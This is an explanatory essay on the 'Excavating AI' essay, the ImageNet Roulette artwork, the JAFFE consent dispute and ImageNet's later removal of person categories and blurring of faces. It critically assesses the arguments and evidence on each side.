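# "Excavating AI", ImageNet Roulette and the origins of the Knowing Machines project

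## What did "Excavating AI" argue about training sets?

Knowing Machines is a research project on how people train machine-learning systems to interpret the world, particularly the datasets they use. According to its website, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, leads the project, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation sponsors it. Crawford dates her interest in the subject to 2016, when she began working with the American artist Trevor Paglen. In the podcast episode *What Lives Inside Our Datasets?*, from Engelberg Center Live!, she recalls that she and Paglen spent two years studying training sets (the collections of examples that such systems learn from), going through images by hand and cataloguing them in giant spreadsheets.

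Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* came out of that study. The AI Now Institute at New York University published it online on 19 September 2019, a week after their exhibition of training images, *Training Humans*, opened at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. The essay has appeared twice more with few changes, in the Liverpool Biennial's journal in March 2021 and in the peer-reviewed journal *AI & Society* that June.

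### Where the labels come from

The essay is about image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. To build one that tells apples from oranges, a developer collects thousands of photographs of each, labels them and runs them through a neural network. The training procedure compares the network's output for each photograph with the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can usually sort photographs it was not trained on. The labelled pictures are the network's only definition of an apple, so a mistake or prejudice in the labels passes into the classifier as if it were fact.

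The essay's main case is ImageNet, a dataset of about 14 million labelled images, which a team then at Princeton first presented in 2009. As Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) explained in *ImageNet*, they took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into "synsets", each standing for one concept, and arranges the synsets from general to specific. It held around 80,000 noun synsets, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 good pictures for each. To find candidates, they put the synonyms into several image search engines, added words from the parent category (so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical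 Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the good ones.

Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained the thing in question. Workers disagreed, especially about difficult categories, so the team had at least ten people vote on a sample from each synset and used the results to calculate how much to trust later votes. A single "yes" made it 85% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 69% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. For some synsets no picture won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the concept "cannot be easily illustrated by images".

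The 2009 version of ImageNet covered twelve groups, including mammals, vehicles and fruit, but people were only added later. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including two of ImageNet's creators, put the full dataset at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 label people. (Crawford and Paglen count 2,833.) Most researchers made little use of these person categories. They used the 1,000 categories of the annual ImageNet competition, only three of which are of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen are therefore slightly wrong to write that the competition left out the person category, but they are right that the field rarely discussed that category.

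In this procedure, the word was always chosen before the picture. A search engine returned a photograph of a stranger for the query "snob", for example, and workers given a dictionary definition of the word agreed that the photograph fitted it.

### Three layers

Crawford and Paglen call their method an "archeology of datasets". They examine a dataset's categories and images to infer what its makers took for granted. They divide a training set into three layers: the taxonomy, which is the full set of categories and how they nest; the individual classes, such as "apple"; and the individual labelled images. They argue that every layer is political, meaning roughly that somebody made a contestable choice about how to describe the world and other people have to live with that description.

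ImageNet inherited its taxonomy from WordNet. Chairs came under seat, furniture, furnishing and artifact, which few people would dispute. The adult human body came under "natural object" and was divided only into male and female. The category for intersex people, which had an outdated name, was in another branch, under "person", "sensualist" and "bisexual". Crawford and Paglen compare this to the Library of Congress, which filed books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until a campaign by librarians ended the practice in 1972.

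At the level of individual classes, "Excavating AI" criticizes ImageNet for treating all nouns alike. Crawford and Paglen borrow the linguist George Lakoff's idea that some nouns are more "nouny" than others: "apple" more than "light", and "light" more than "health". ImageNet's person categories mix occupations with races, nationalities and judgments of character. One category is "debtor", but a photograph can't show whether someone is in debt. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" are separate categories, though a promotion doesn't change how a person looks.

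"Excavating AI" also criticises the labels given to individual photographs. One photograph labelled "snob" shows a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat with one arm around her pregnant stomach, and nothing in it supports the label. Another, labelled "toy", shows a toddler in torn and dirty clothes holding a soot-stained doll. That label is accurate, and the instructions told workers to disregard everything else in the picture, but Crawford and Paglen object to how much the word leaves out. To show the effect of such labels once a machine has learned them, Paglen's studio made the artwork ImageNet Roulette, a classifier trained only on the person categories.

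### Faces, skulls and physiognomy

ImageNet's makers set out to illustrate the nouns in a dictionary, and some of those nouns refer to people. "Excavating AI" also discusses two datasets made specifically to describe faces.

UTKFace, from the University of Tennessee at Knoxville, has more than 20,000 images of faces, each labelled with an age from 0 to 116, a gender (0 for male, 1 for female) and a race (0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others"). Crawford and Paglen object to allowing only two genders and to treating a photograph as enough to tell them apart. The list of races reminds them of apartheid South Africa, where the state sorted the population into four groups by appearance and reputation, and reclassified many people, some of them several times. The reclassifications are the most useful part of the comparison because they show that even officials who saw people in person,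 and had a strong incentive to settle the matter, could not apply the categories consistently.

Critics had shown that IBM's facial-recognition software often failed on people with darker skin. In January 2019 the company responded with Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million photographs from Flickr, chosen to balance skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. Its researchers decided that age, gender and skin colour did not fully capture how faces vary, so they added measurements of facial symmetry and skull shape. For age and gender they also used the guesses of three paid workers per photograph, who could again choose only male or female for gender. Crawford and Paglen conclude that "diversity" had come to mean a wider range of skull shapes, and argue that having equal numbers in each category does not make the categories fair.

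Crawford and Paglen connect both datasets to physiognomy, the old belief that a person's face and body reveal their character. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton and Cesare Lombroso made composite portraits of criminals and measured skulls, hoping to see criminality directly. Citing the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, Crawford and Paglen add that many of Lombroso's school were liberals and socialists who expected measurement to make justice fairer, a motive uncomfortably close to IBM's.

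The comparison fits some of these cases much better than others. Labeling a stranger a "snob" from a photograph is physiognomy in the full sense. Guessing someone's age is not, because a face does show age approximately. IBM measured skulls to describe how faces differ and drew no conclusions about intelligence or character. Michael Lyons, a face-perception researcher at Ritsumeikan University in Japan and the essay's most persistent critic, also thinks the history is overdone. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) criticizes the essay for passing too quickly over a well-documented controversy about the revival of physiognomy.

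### The argument, and how it fares with apples

Without the examples, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who trains a classifier on labelled images assumes that each label names a fixed concept, the same for everybody.
2. They also assume that the concept is visible, so that pictures under one label share a pattern that statistics can find.
3. Many labels for people name something that is not fixed, or not visible, or neither.
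4. Collecting and labelling images is therefore a form of politics. No training set is neutral, and there is no easy technical fix in deleting offensive terms or balancing the demographics.

The first three steps of the argument are about faulty labels, most of them for people, but the fourth applies to every training set. Crawford and Paglen intend it to be that broad, since they mention "corn" in the same sentence as "kleptomaniacs" when they list the assumptions.

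The second assumption is close to true for corn and apples. When Deng and colleagues had an independent group check 80 synsets of mammals and vehicles, 99.7% of the images were correctly labeled. Anyone who doubts such a label can check it by looking at the picture, but no one can tell from a photograph whether a person is a "debtor".

Crawford and Paglen also attribute a stronger assumption to engineers than the method requires. They write that it presupposes an "essence" common to every instance of a concept, but a neural network needs only enough regularity in the examples to make good predictions. It can find that regularity in red apples, green apples and sliced apples that have no single feature in common. This weaker assumption is harmless for fruit, but it supports a better argument against classifying people than the one Crawford and Paglen make. A network trained on images labelled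 "debtor" will also find regularities, but they will come from what search engines return for the word and whom workers accept as a likely debtor, which together give a fairly accurate record of a stereotype.

The important distinction is between what a picture can show and what it cannot, which is not quite the same as the distinction between people and things. A scuba diver is recognisable from the equipment. Deng and colleagues themselves gave "two-year-old horse" as an example of a synset that is hard to illustrate, and Yang and colleagues ask whether anyone could pick out a philanthropist from a photograph. The milder point that somebody chose the categories does apply to apples. ImageNet has separate entries for apple butter, apple maggots and apple turnovers because it took them from an English lexical database, and another language or another decade would have produced a different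 list. The list is therefore not neutral, though it doesn't wrong anybody.

In *Ethics and AI Classification* (2025), the philosopher Nahum Brown finds the same uncertainty about scope in Crawford's later book, *Atlas of AI* (2021), and separates five arguments that run together in it. One is that we can catalogue objects successfully, but people are not reducible to things, because they are ends in themselves and a catalogue treats them as material. Two others apply even to objects such as apples. One is that any act of classifying encodes power, and the other is that turning anything into data strips it of context and quality. Brown thinks Crawford favours the argument from power but never quite decides whether the distortions can be fixed.

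The 2019 essay is inconsistent in the same way. Its remark that ImageNet shows what happens "when people are categorized like objects" implies that categorizing objects is acceptable, but its claim that no vantage point is neutral implies that it isn't. Nearly all of its evidence supports the narrower claim that the problem is categorizing people. As Brown points out, that claim has its own problem, because it needs a clear boundary between persons and things, and animals, for example, are hard to place.

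On the narrower reading, deleting the labels that pictures cannot support would partly fix the problem. The ImageNet team later tried something similar. But Yang and colleagues themselves warn that even an inoffensive label may not be "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer from an image, which is most of what Crawford and Paglen wanted them to admit. Deleting labels also doesn't settle who gets to draw up the list of labels or whether the people in the photographs ever agreed to be included.

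### The trouble with JAFFE

Crawford and Paglen introduce their three layers with JAFFE, the Japanese Female Facial Expression database, which is much smaller than ImageNet. In it, ten women pose happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face. Crawford and Paglen write that the dataset is intended to help machine-learning systems recognise and label these emotions in new pictures. They then list the assumptions behind it: that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, that a facial expression has a fixed relationship to a "true emotional state", and that this relationship is uniform across the women.

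Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence and rejects almost all of it. Lyons made JAFFE with two psychologists at Kyushu University, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. The three photographed the women in 1996 for an experiment on perception. They had a mathematical model of how the brain might represent a facial expression, based on a simplified description of cells in the visual cortex, and wanted to test whether faces that were similar according to the model also seemed similar to people. They asked 60 Japanese women to rate each photograph from 1 to 5 on each of six emotion words, then averaged the answers, giving each picture six scores. They then compared how similar the pictures were according to these scores with how similar they were according to the model. The comparison did not directly use the names of the poses or what the posers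 felt.

The documentation supports Lyons. According to a file distributed with the pictures, the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion" and the label records only what the researchers asked the woman to pose. The ratings are hard to reconcile with a fixed and uniform link between facial expressions and emotions. Of the photographs posed as fear, only 25% were rated highest for fear, while 31% were rated highest for surprise and 28% for disgust. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger. Lyons calls the essay's account a straw man, a set of foolish claims invented because they were easy to refute.

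Lyons is plainly right about JAFFE's purpose, but his own account shows that its use is a less one-sided matter. In 1997 a visiting computer-vision researcher, Zhengyou Zhang, suggested training a neural network to classify the JAFFE images. Lyons co-authored the resulting paper, which went to the same conference as the original study. JAFFE then became such a common benchmark for programs that classify expressions that Lyons publicly questioned the practice in 2007. He also concedes that users who had not read the documentation might take the labels for emotions. Someone who trains a classifier on the pose names and discards the ratings does make several of the assumptions on Crawford and Paglen's list. Crawford and Paglen's mistake was to attribute those assumptions to the dataset and, by implication, to the people who made it.

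The analysis of ImageNet does not depend on any of this, because its categories and labelled pictures can be inspected directly. UTKFace, too, does assign each face a race from a list of five. But the episode shows a weakness in the three layers as a general method. They leave out the most informative parts of JAFFE, its ratings and its written warning, as well as the purpose for which a dataset was made and how others later used it. Someone who looks only at categories and labels can mistake material from a psychology experiment for a training set for emotion detection. Lyons proposes a distinction that would have helped, between constructed datasets, which researchers photograph themselves with their subjects' consent, and scraped datasets, which they gather in bulk from the internet.

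Lyons is defending his own work, and his tone is often harsh, but he says he is sympathetic to the essay's overall aims and accepts that some training sets rest on dubious ideas. He goes further than Crawford and Paglen in one respect: he argues that surveillance would still favour the watcher over the watched even if engineers and humanities scholars corrected every taxonomy.

### The correction

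Lyons complained to the publisher, Springer Nature, soon after AI & Society published the essay in June 2021. By his account in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (2021), the publisher took the article off the journal's website for a time and opened an investigation, which ended in August with a decision to remove the JAFFE images. (He also objected that the two had exhibited the women's faces without their consent, which is a separate dispute.)

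The formal notice, *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), followed on 23 November. The editor-in-chief removed one figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", updated part of another, and deleted the sentence giving Crawford and Paglen's understanding of what JAFFE was intended for. The notice does not describe that sentence as false or mention any change to the list of assumptions that follows it, which was the larger part of Lyons's complaint. Crawford and Paglen's clarifications in the notice concern figure references, image sources and a caption.

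Only the journal corrected its version. The essay's website still included the deleted sentence in August 2026, as did the Liverpool Biennial's reprint in March 2026.

Neither author appears to have published a point-by-point reply. Lyons first wrote to them in November 2019, and says that neither addressed his concerns then or later. The nearest to a reply is a pair of tweets Paglen posted on 9 September 2021, which Lyons reproduces. In them Paglen called Lyons a harasser and a phrenologist and accused him of trying to shut down Paglen's publications. Lyons denies the accusations, and his is the only detailed account of the exchange.

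## How did ImageNet Roulette work, and what were the objections?

ImageNet Roulette was a program that labelled a photograph of a person with one of ImageNet's person categories. Leif Ryge, a developer in Berlin, wrote it for Paglen's studio. It was shown in *Training Humans*, and until late September 2019 anyone could also try it online with a selfie.

### From a photograph to a label

The studio trained a neural network only on ImageNet's pictures of people, using Caffe, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley. According to the website of *ImageNet Roulette* (2019), the studio left out proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures. The website gives the number of remaining labels as over 2,500, while Barber (2019) counted 2,395 in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, an article for Wired.

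When a user uploaded a picture, a separate face-detection program searched it for faces. The software passed each face to the network, which assigned it a label. The user got the original picture back with a box around each face and its label attached. If the detector found no face, the software passed the whole scene to the network and printed the label in the upper left corner. The site also gave WordNet's definitions of the labels, such as "a person who grins" for "grinner".

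Once trained, ImageNet Roulette's network labelled new faces without going back to the stored training photographs. Some press accounts got this wrong. The BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* describes the app as looking up the stored photographs most like the user's and reporting the tag that workers gave them.

A classifier of this kind has one output for each category. It usually converts these outputs into scores that add up to 1, and the program reports the category with the highest score. In an invented example with three categories, a photograph scores 0.40 for "nonsmoker", 0.35 for "grinner" and 0.25 for "psycholinguist". The program returns "nonsmoker", although the other two labels together scored 0.60, and the user cannot tell how close the result was. With 2,395 categories, the winning score could in principle be barely above 1/2,395, or about 0.04%.

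The list had no entry for "none of these" or "impossible to tell". Every category was a kind of person, and the scores would add up to 1 even for a photograph of a cat, so the cat would get a person's label. The BBC reported that users did upload pictures of their pets. The most cautious result possible was a very broad category. Some users got "woman" or "person", according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), while one of Axios' own reporters got "flibbertigibbet".

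Cropping each photo to the face probably made the labels worse. The site's description does not mention cropping the training pictures this way. If the studio left them whole, the network learned to recognise welders, for example, partly from masks and torches, and then labelled people without those clues.

### What users saw

The site began to spread on Twitter around 15 September 2019, three days after the exhibition opened. At one point that week it was producing more than 100,000 labels an hour, according to The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019), a reprint of a New York Times story. Paglen told Axios that people were accessing it more than a million times a day.

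Some of the labels were reasonable. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reported that the program labelled John F. Kennedy "politician" and the broadcaster Diane Sawyer "newsreader". Other labels were insulting, and users noticed that the insults depended on race. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, uploaded a smiling photograph and got "wrongdoer" and "offender". Hyperallergic's *600,000 Images Removed from AI Database After Art Project Exposes Racist Bias* reported that every picture the New York Times journalist Jamal Jordan tried got a string of racial terms beginning "Black, Black African". In a photograph of two presidential candidates, the program labelled Andrew Yang, who is Asian American, "Buddhist", which he is not, and Joe Biden "grinner". It labelled one white woman "stunner, looker, mantrap".

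Smithsonian magazine, citing NBC News, reported that the program tended to label white people by occupation or some other function and people with darker skin by race alone. The evidence for this pattern is the results people chose to post, and they had more reason to post a slur than a dull label. The site did not store uploads, so they can't be used to measure how often each group got each label. The pattern is also clearer for racial labels than for criminal ones. Newcomb (2019), in *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself*, reported that people with darker skin were getting "convict" and "first offender", but BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* reported that its white author got "first offender" too.

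The likely explanation is in the training pictures. If search engines returned mostly white people for words like "grinner" and "psycholinguist", a large share of the dark-skinned faces in the training set would have been under racial categories, and the network would have learned to connect those categories with dark skin. The cropping may also have contributed. One man uploaded several photographs of himself in different clothes and places and got "black" each time, after the software had cut away most of what differed between them.

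Some users found the demonstration itself offensive. Julia Carrie Wong, a Guardian reporter whom the program labelled with racial slurs, wrote of "feeling kind of sad and unsettled because a robot was racist to you", in a tweet that Nylon quoted. In the art magazine Frieze, the critic Orit Gat (2019) called the tags shocking and found the project's "telling-it-like-it-is mentality" offensive. Crawford and Paglen had warned on the site of "racist, misogynistic and cruel results". They wrote that they had struggled with the problem and that they thought it better for people to see the categories than to accept them unknowingly. But the people the labels hurt most often had little need of the demonstration. Kima thought the project showed the problem well, but added, "not that I wasn't aware of the problem before".

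Crawford and Paglen took the website down on 27 September, saying it had "achieved its aims" by starting a public conversation about training data. A few days earlier, the ImageNet team had announced that it would remove about half of the pictures in the person categories, a project it had begun well before the site became popular. Paglen writes in *ImageNet Roulette*, a page on his studio's website, that the artwork survives only as an installation in museums and galleries.

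### Did anyone use these categories?

The main technical objection was that hardly anyone trained models on ImageNet's full set of person categories. A spokesperson for ImageNet told BuzzFeed News that the dataset was meant to help computers identify generic objects, "for example a microwave, zebra or fountain". Barber explained that the models later used in other research and in products were typically trained on the challenge subset, which has three categories of people. A classifier trained on that subset can't label anyone a wrongdoer, because the word is not among its possible outputs. According to Axios, some AI experts therefore complained that the demonstration gave a false impression of ImageNet.

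Crawford and Paglen had conceded in their essay that people typically used ImageNet for recognising objects. They presented the artwork as a provocation that let the training set "speak for itself", and Paglen told Barber that he wanted to "look at images that weren't meant to be looked at". That is a fair answer if the claim is only about ImageNet. But Paglen also told the New York Times that the project was meant to let people see "how we are being processed and categorized all the time", which is a claim about systems in use, and ImageNet Roulette is no evidence for it. Some of the press made the same leap. Hyperallergic wrote that the project had exposed bias in ImageNet's "artificial intelligence system", but ImageNet is a collection of pictures, and the system that produced the labels belonged to Paglen's studio.

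The phrase "speak for itself" also leaves out several decisions the studio made. The studio trained the network only on images of people, gave it only the face when a photo contained one, and displayed the highest-scoring label even when the score was low. A version with a minimum score for showing a label would probably have produced fewer insults and been shared by fewer people.

ImageNet Roulette shows that the person categories were usable as training data. Each category it kept had at least 100 pictures, and a network trained on them in a fairly ordinary way would label strangers with words like "wrongdoer". A single label is much weaker evidence about the pictures behind it. If the program labels someone a "nonsmoker", the cause may be a pattern in ImageNet's photographs of nonsmokers or just a poor guess, and BuzzFeed News judged the output "mostly gibberish". A better way to learn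 what ImageNet's "debtors" look like is to open the category and look at the pictures, as Crawford and Paglen did for the essay.

A better argument about deployed systems concerns the categories that the artwork left out. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who has studied bias in ImageNet, told Barber that about 15% of the images outside the person categories also contain people. A network can learn accidental associations from these images, for example between black people and the label "basketball", or between computers and young white men. Barber thought such biases were more likely to have reached widely used models than anything in the person categories.

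### Training Humans and the question of consent

The people in the photographs on the gallery walls had not chosen to be there, unlike the users of ImageNet Roulette, who had chosen to upload their faces.

*Training Humans* ran at Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan until 24 February 2020. The foundation's *Training Humans Symposium* (2019) calls it the first major photography show devoted to training images. Crawford and Paglen selected datasets from the 1960s onwards and hung the pictures like photographs in any other exhibition. In *Training Humans*, a statement on his website, Paglen says they wanted to treat the pictures as "a kind of vernacular photography", meaning everyday pictures made without artistic intent. One set, FERET, consisted of portraits that a US military counterdrug programme had paid for in the 1990s to develop face recognition. Another contained mugshots of people,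 now dead, who had been arrested several times, which let researchers track how their faces changed. The show also included the JAFFE pictures.

A smaller show, *Making Faces*, followed in Paris on 19 and 20 January 2020, during haute couture week. It was part of Prada Mode, which Prada describes as a "travelling social club", and took place at Maxim's, a restaurant dating from 1893. Crawford and Paglen displayed training images among phrenological busts, callipers, old mugshots and patent applications from technology companies.

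In the essay, Crawford and Paglen criticise ImageNet's makers for taking people's selfies and holiday photographs without their knowledge. Lyons argued in 2020 that the two exhibitions broke the same principle, and with less excuse. He distinguished scraped datasets, where it is hard to establish what the people pictured agreed to, from constructed ones, where there is a record. The volunteers in JAFFE, FERET and Cohn-Kanade, another set of facial expressions in the show, gave informed consent for non-commercial scientific research in projects overseen by ethics committees. The terms let researchers print a limited number of pictures in scholarly articles but forbade redistribution. Lyons wrote in 2021 that *Training Humans* nevertheless displayed more than a hundred JAFFE images, and that nobody had asked or told the dataset's makers.

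The consequences went beyond the gallery. Visitors and press photographers took pictures of the walls, and these spread to Instagram, Twitter, news sites and YouTube. By Lyons's account, Getty Images put one on sale that clearly showed the face of a JAFFE volunteer, by then a professional with a public profile, who was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her. It took him several days of emails and international calls to have it removed. The essay's own website used a JAFFE face as its icon for more than eleven months, so that anyone who shared the link on social media also shared the woman's picture. A Netflix documentary broadcast some of the images after Lyons had refused permission. In it, he says, Crawford attributed military origins and funding to the research behind them, a claim he calls groundless. (The military did fund FERET, as Document Journal noted when the exhibition opened.)

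Crawford answered in an interview with Gaia Tedone, whose essay on the exhibitions, *From Spectacle to Extraction*, was published in 2020. Lyons quotes her as saying that they had been "really careful" to let people who saw themselves or someone they knew have the face removed. She called this a freedom and "a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist". Lyons replied that it isn't consent unless it comes before the use, and that IBM had made much the same offer to people in its Diversity in Faces dataset.

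The offer was also of little use to the JAFFE volunteers. To take it up, a woman photographed in Japan in 1996 would have had to hear about an exhibition in Milan, and Lyons himself did not notice that the pictures had spread until August 2020, after both shows had closed. Taking a photograph off the wall would not have removed the copies online. Crawford and Paglen clearly understood the problem, because they redacted the faces in the ImageNet photographs that illustrate their essay. Redacting the faces in JAFFE would have left almost nothing to see, but the dataset's makers were easy to identify and could have passed a request on to the volunteers.

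The Fondazione Prada defended the exhibitions differently, claiming in a letter of 6 August 2020, which Lyons cites, that the use of the pictures was non-commercial scientific research. Lyons calls this "an untenable semantic stretch". He points out that visitors to the Milan show bought tickets (€10 at full price, according to Yatzer's exhibition listing, *Kate Crawford*), that the bookshop sold a catalogue containing JAFFE images, and that the head of the Prada Group took a visible part in the Paris event.

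The ticket price is the weakest of these points, since many non-profit museums charge admission. The Paris event is much harder to defend as non-commercial. Prada Group's *Prada Mode Paris* lists parties, live music and two days of food by the chef of a starred restaurant. Even if both shows were non-commercial, "scientific research" is an odd description of them, and the terms allowed pictures to be reproduced in scholarly articles but not on gallery walls.

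Lyons also compares the exhibitions with what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies take personal data for free and sell products made from it. *Training Humans Not Machines* (Moravec, 2024) makes a milder and more general version of the point. It argues that artists who criticise AI work inside the economy they are criticising, and partly affirm it by making it their subject. Lyons's comparison is unfair in one respect, because Crawford and Paglen were not using the faces to track anyone or predict their behaviour. It is reasonable on the narrower question of who gained from the pictures and who had a say in their use.

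Lyons's charge of a double standard depends on the essay's case against scraping, so it does not weaken that case. Like Crawford and Paglen, he holds that people should decide what others do with their faces, but he applies the rule more strictly and allows no exception for work that criticises surveillance.

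## What did ImageNet remove, why, and did the removal reach the models?

In March 2021 the ImageNet team released a version of the dataset that left out 2,674 of its 2,832 person categories and about 89% of the pictures in them. The team had begun this work a year before ImageNet Roulette became popular, though many people credited the artwork with the removal.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
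|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team's project begins, by its own account |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of everything except the challenge subset |
| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review |
| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| About 15 September 2019 | ImageNet Roulette starts to spread on Twitter |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces that it will remove about 600,000 images |
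| 19 September 2019 | "Excavating AI" appears online |
| January 2020 | The team presents its paper at a conference |
| 11 March 2021 | The team releases the reduced dataset |

The dates for the project come from the ImageNet team, but its critics Crawford and Paglen confirm the most important one. They write in their essay that 1.2 million photographs of people became inaccessible in January 2019, while the website showed only a maintenance notice. The public didn't notice ImageNet Roulette until eight months later, so it can't have caused the withdrawal.

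The art press instead linked the announcement to the artwork. Ruiz (2019), in the Art Newspaper report *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, wrote that the announcement "follows the launch" of the artwork. Hyperallergic wrote that ImageNet would remove the pictures "after an art project exposed racial bias". The announcement did come after the artwork, but most readers would take "after" to mean "because". Ruiz did point out that the team's statement does not refer to the artwork.

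In the current version of that statement, Yang and colleagues write that the work was "initiated, conceptualized, and executed solely by the above authors", and they repeat the claim in their paper. The statement also mentions the paper's 2020 publication, so somebody edited it after 17 September. The quoted sentence may be a reply to the headlines.

The dates rule out the artwork as the origin of the project, but it could still have influenced it. The team made its announcement before peer review was complete, two days after the site began to spread and after eight months without publicly explaining why the pictures had gone. The publicity may well have decided the timing. Crawford and Paglen's essay also thanks Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, for feedback or other help. The two groups were therefore in some contact, though the acknowledgement doesn't specify when or about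 what.

Crawford and Paglen did not claim to have caused the removal. In the statement Ruiz quotes, they applauded the team for "taking the first step" after "ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was". That description is hard to reconcile with their own account of events in January.

### How the team chose what to remove

The team had tried to keep offensive words out of ImageNet in 2009 by dropping any category whose WordNet definition described it as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many got through. For the new project, 12 graduate students went through the names and definitions of all the person categories. They marked a category "offensive" if the word was insulting in any context, such as a racial slur, and "sensitive" if it could offend when misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They were told to mark anything doubtful as unsafe and to ignore whether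 a picture could show the category. They judged 438 categories offensive and 1,155 sensitive. These 1,593 categories contained 600,040 images.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated the other 1,239 categories for imageability, a measure from psycholinguistics of how easily a word calls up a mental image. They scored each word from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy"). The team mixed in 20 test words with obvious answers, such as "nurse" (5) and "agnostic" (1), and threw out all the ratings of anyone whose typical error on these was two points or more. It kept collecting ratings for a category until the latest three all fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, which took an average of 8.8 ratings per category.

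Yang and colleagues looked through the results and set the cut-off at 4, adding that other researchers were free to change it. "Hobbyist" (1.20) and "bookworm" (3.77) scored below it, while "cashier" (4.20) and "rock star" (4.86) scored above it. In all, 1,081 categories with 443,547 images scored below 4, leaving 158 categories with 133,697 images.

The team described several weaknesses in this method. People can find a word easy to picture even if a photograph can't show what it means. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, perhaps because the raters thought of their own. Raters also gave low scores to words they didn't know. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36. The pictures in the surviving categories still reflect what search engines return. Most pictures under "mother" show women holding children, although a woman pictured without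 children can also be a mother.

The team also removed about 60 categories that people found easy to picture, because the labels might do harm. The September announcement included imageability ratings for the sensitive categories, and 219 categories in all scored above 4, compared with 158 at 4 or above after the team excluded the sensitive ones. Oddly, the students' instructions gave "woman" as an example of a sensitive category, but "daughter" passed as safe.

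Another experiment in the paper supports the suspicion that a classifier can learn a label with no visible meaning, in which case high accuracy is no evidence that the label names something visible. The team trained a network on 143 of the safe categories and tested it on pictures held back from training. The network was right 63.8% of the time for categories with an imageability score of 4 or more and 53.0% for the rest, a modest difference (the correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23). The category "Ancient", for a person who lived in ancient times, scored just 2.5, yet the network recognised 89% of its pictures. Search engines had returned photographs of ancient artefacts and workers had accepted them, so the network had learned to recognise artefacts.

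### Who was in the remaining pictures

Removing categories did not change who appeared in the ones that remained. The team sampled 100 pictures from each of the 139 remaining categories with at least 100 pictures, and crowd workers recorded the apparent gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age group of the people shown. Women were under-represented overall. On average, only 6.2% of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin, and the exceptions mostly followed stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). The figure for "first lady" was 51.9% because most of the pictures were of Michelle Obama.

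This is uncomfortably close to what Crawford and Paglen criticise in UTKFace and Diversity in Faces, since it relies on strangers guessing someone's gender from a photograph. Yang and colleagues saw part of the danger and decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong guess could distress the person shown. Instead they proposed a web tool that would balance a category by leaving out some pictures of the over-represented groups. As a result, other researchers can't use the labels to check whether a model makes more mistakes with one group than another.

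### The 2021 release

In the paper, the team had promised to delete the 1,593 unsafe categories but only to flag the 1,081 that people found hard to picture. The release of March 2021 left out both groups. Before-and-after counts in Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, confirm this:

| | 2011 version | 2021 version | Difference | Unsafe + hard to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
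| Images | 14,197,087 | 13,153,500 | 1,043,587 | 600,040 + 443,547 |
| Categories | 21,841 | 19,167 | 2,674 | 1,593 + 1,081 |

The sums match exactly, although the 2011 image total is 35 lower than in the team's paper. The release notice by ImageNet (2021) gives a different number of removed categories, 2,702, without explanation. Both the paper and the later counts give 2,674, so the number in the notice is probably a mistake.

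The release did not change the challenge subset, because its three person categories had passed both tests. Most ImageNet research uses that subset, so the removal could not have affected most models.

The challenge subset had a problem of its own, in its pictures. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, searched it with automated tools and then by eye. They found about 60 pictures that were pornographic, voyeuristic or showed exposed private parts, in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". With reverse image search they could put names to some of the people in the dataset, mostly women, including teachers and professors. They wanted the dataset's makers to delete such pictures or replace them with photographs of people who had agreed and received payment, and they suggested blurring faces. (They also found racial slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, another dataset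 based on WordNet, and its makers at MIT withdrew it.)

The ImageNet team blurred the faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, used Amazon's face detector and crowd workers to find 562,626 faces in the challenge subset. Faces appeared in 17% of the pictures, including over 90% of those in the "volleyball" category. When the team trained standard networks on the blurred pictures, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the networks adapted to other tasks about as well as those trained on the original pictures. The team warned that blurring does not guarantee privacy, because a person's height or clothes can still identify them.

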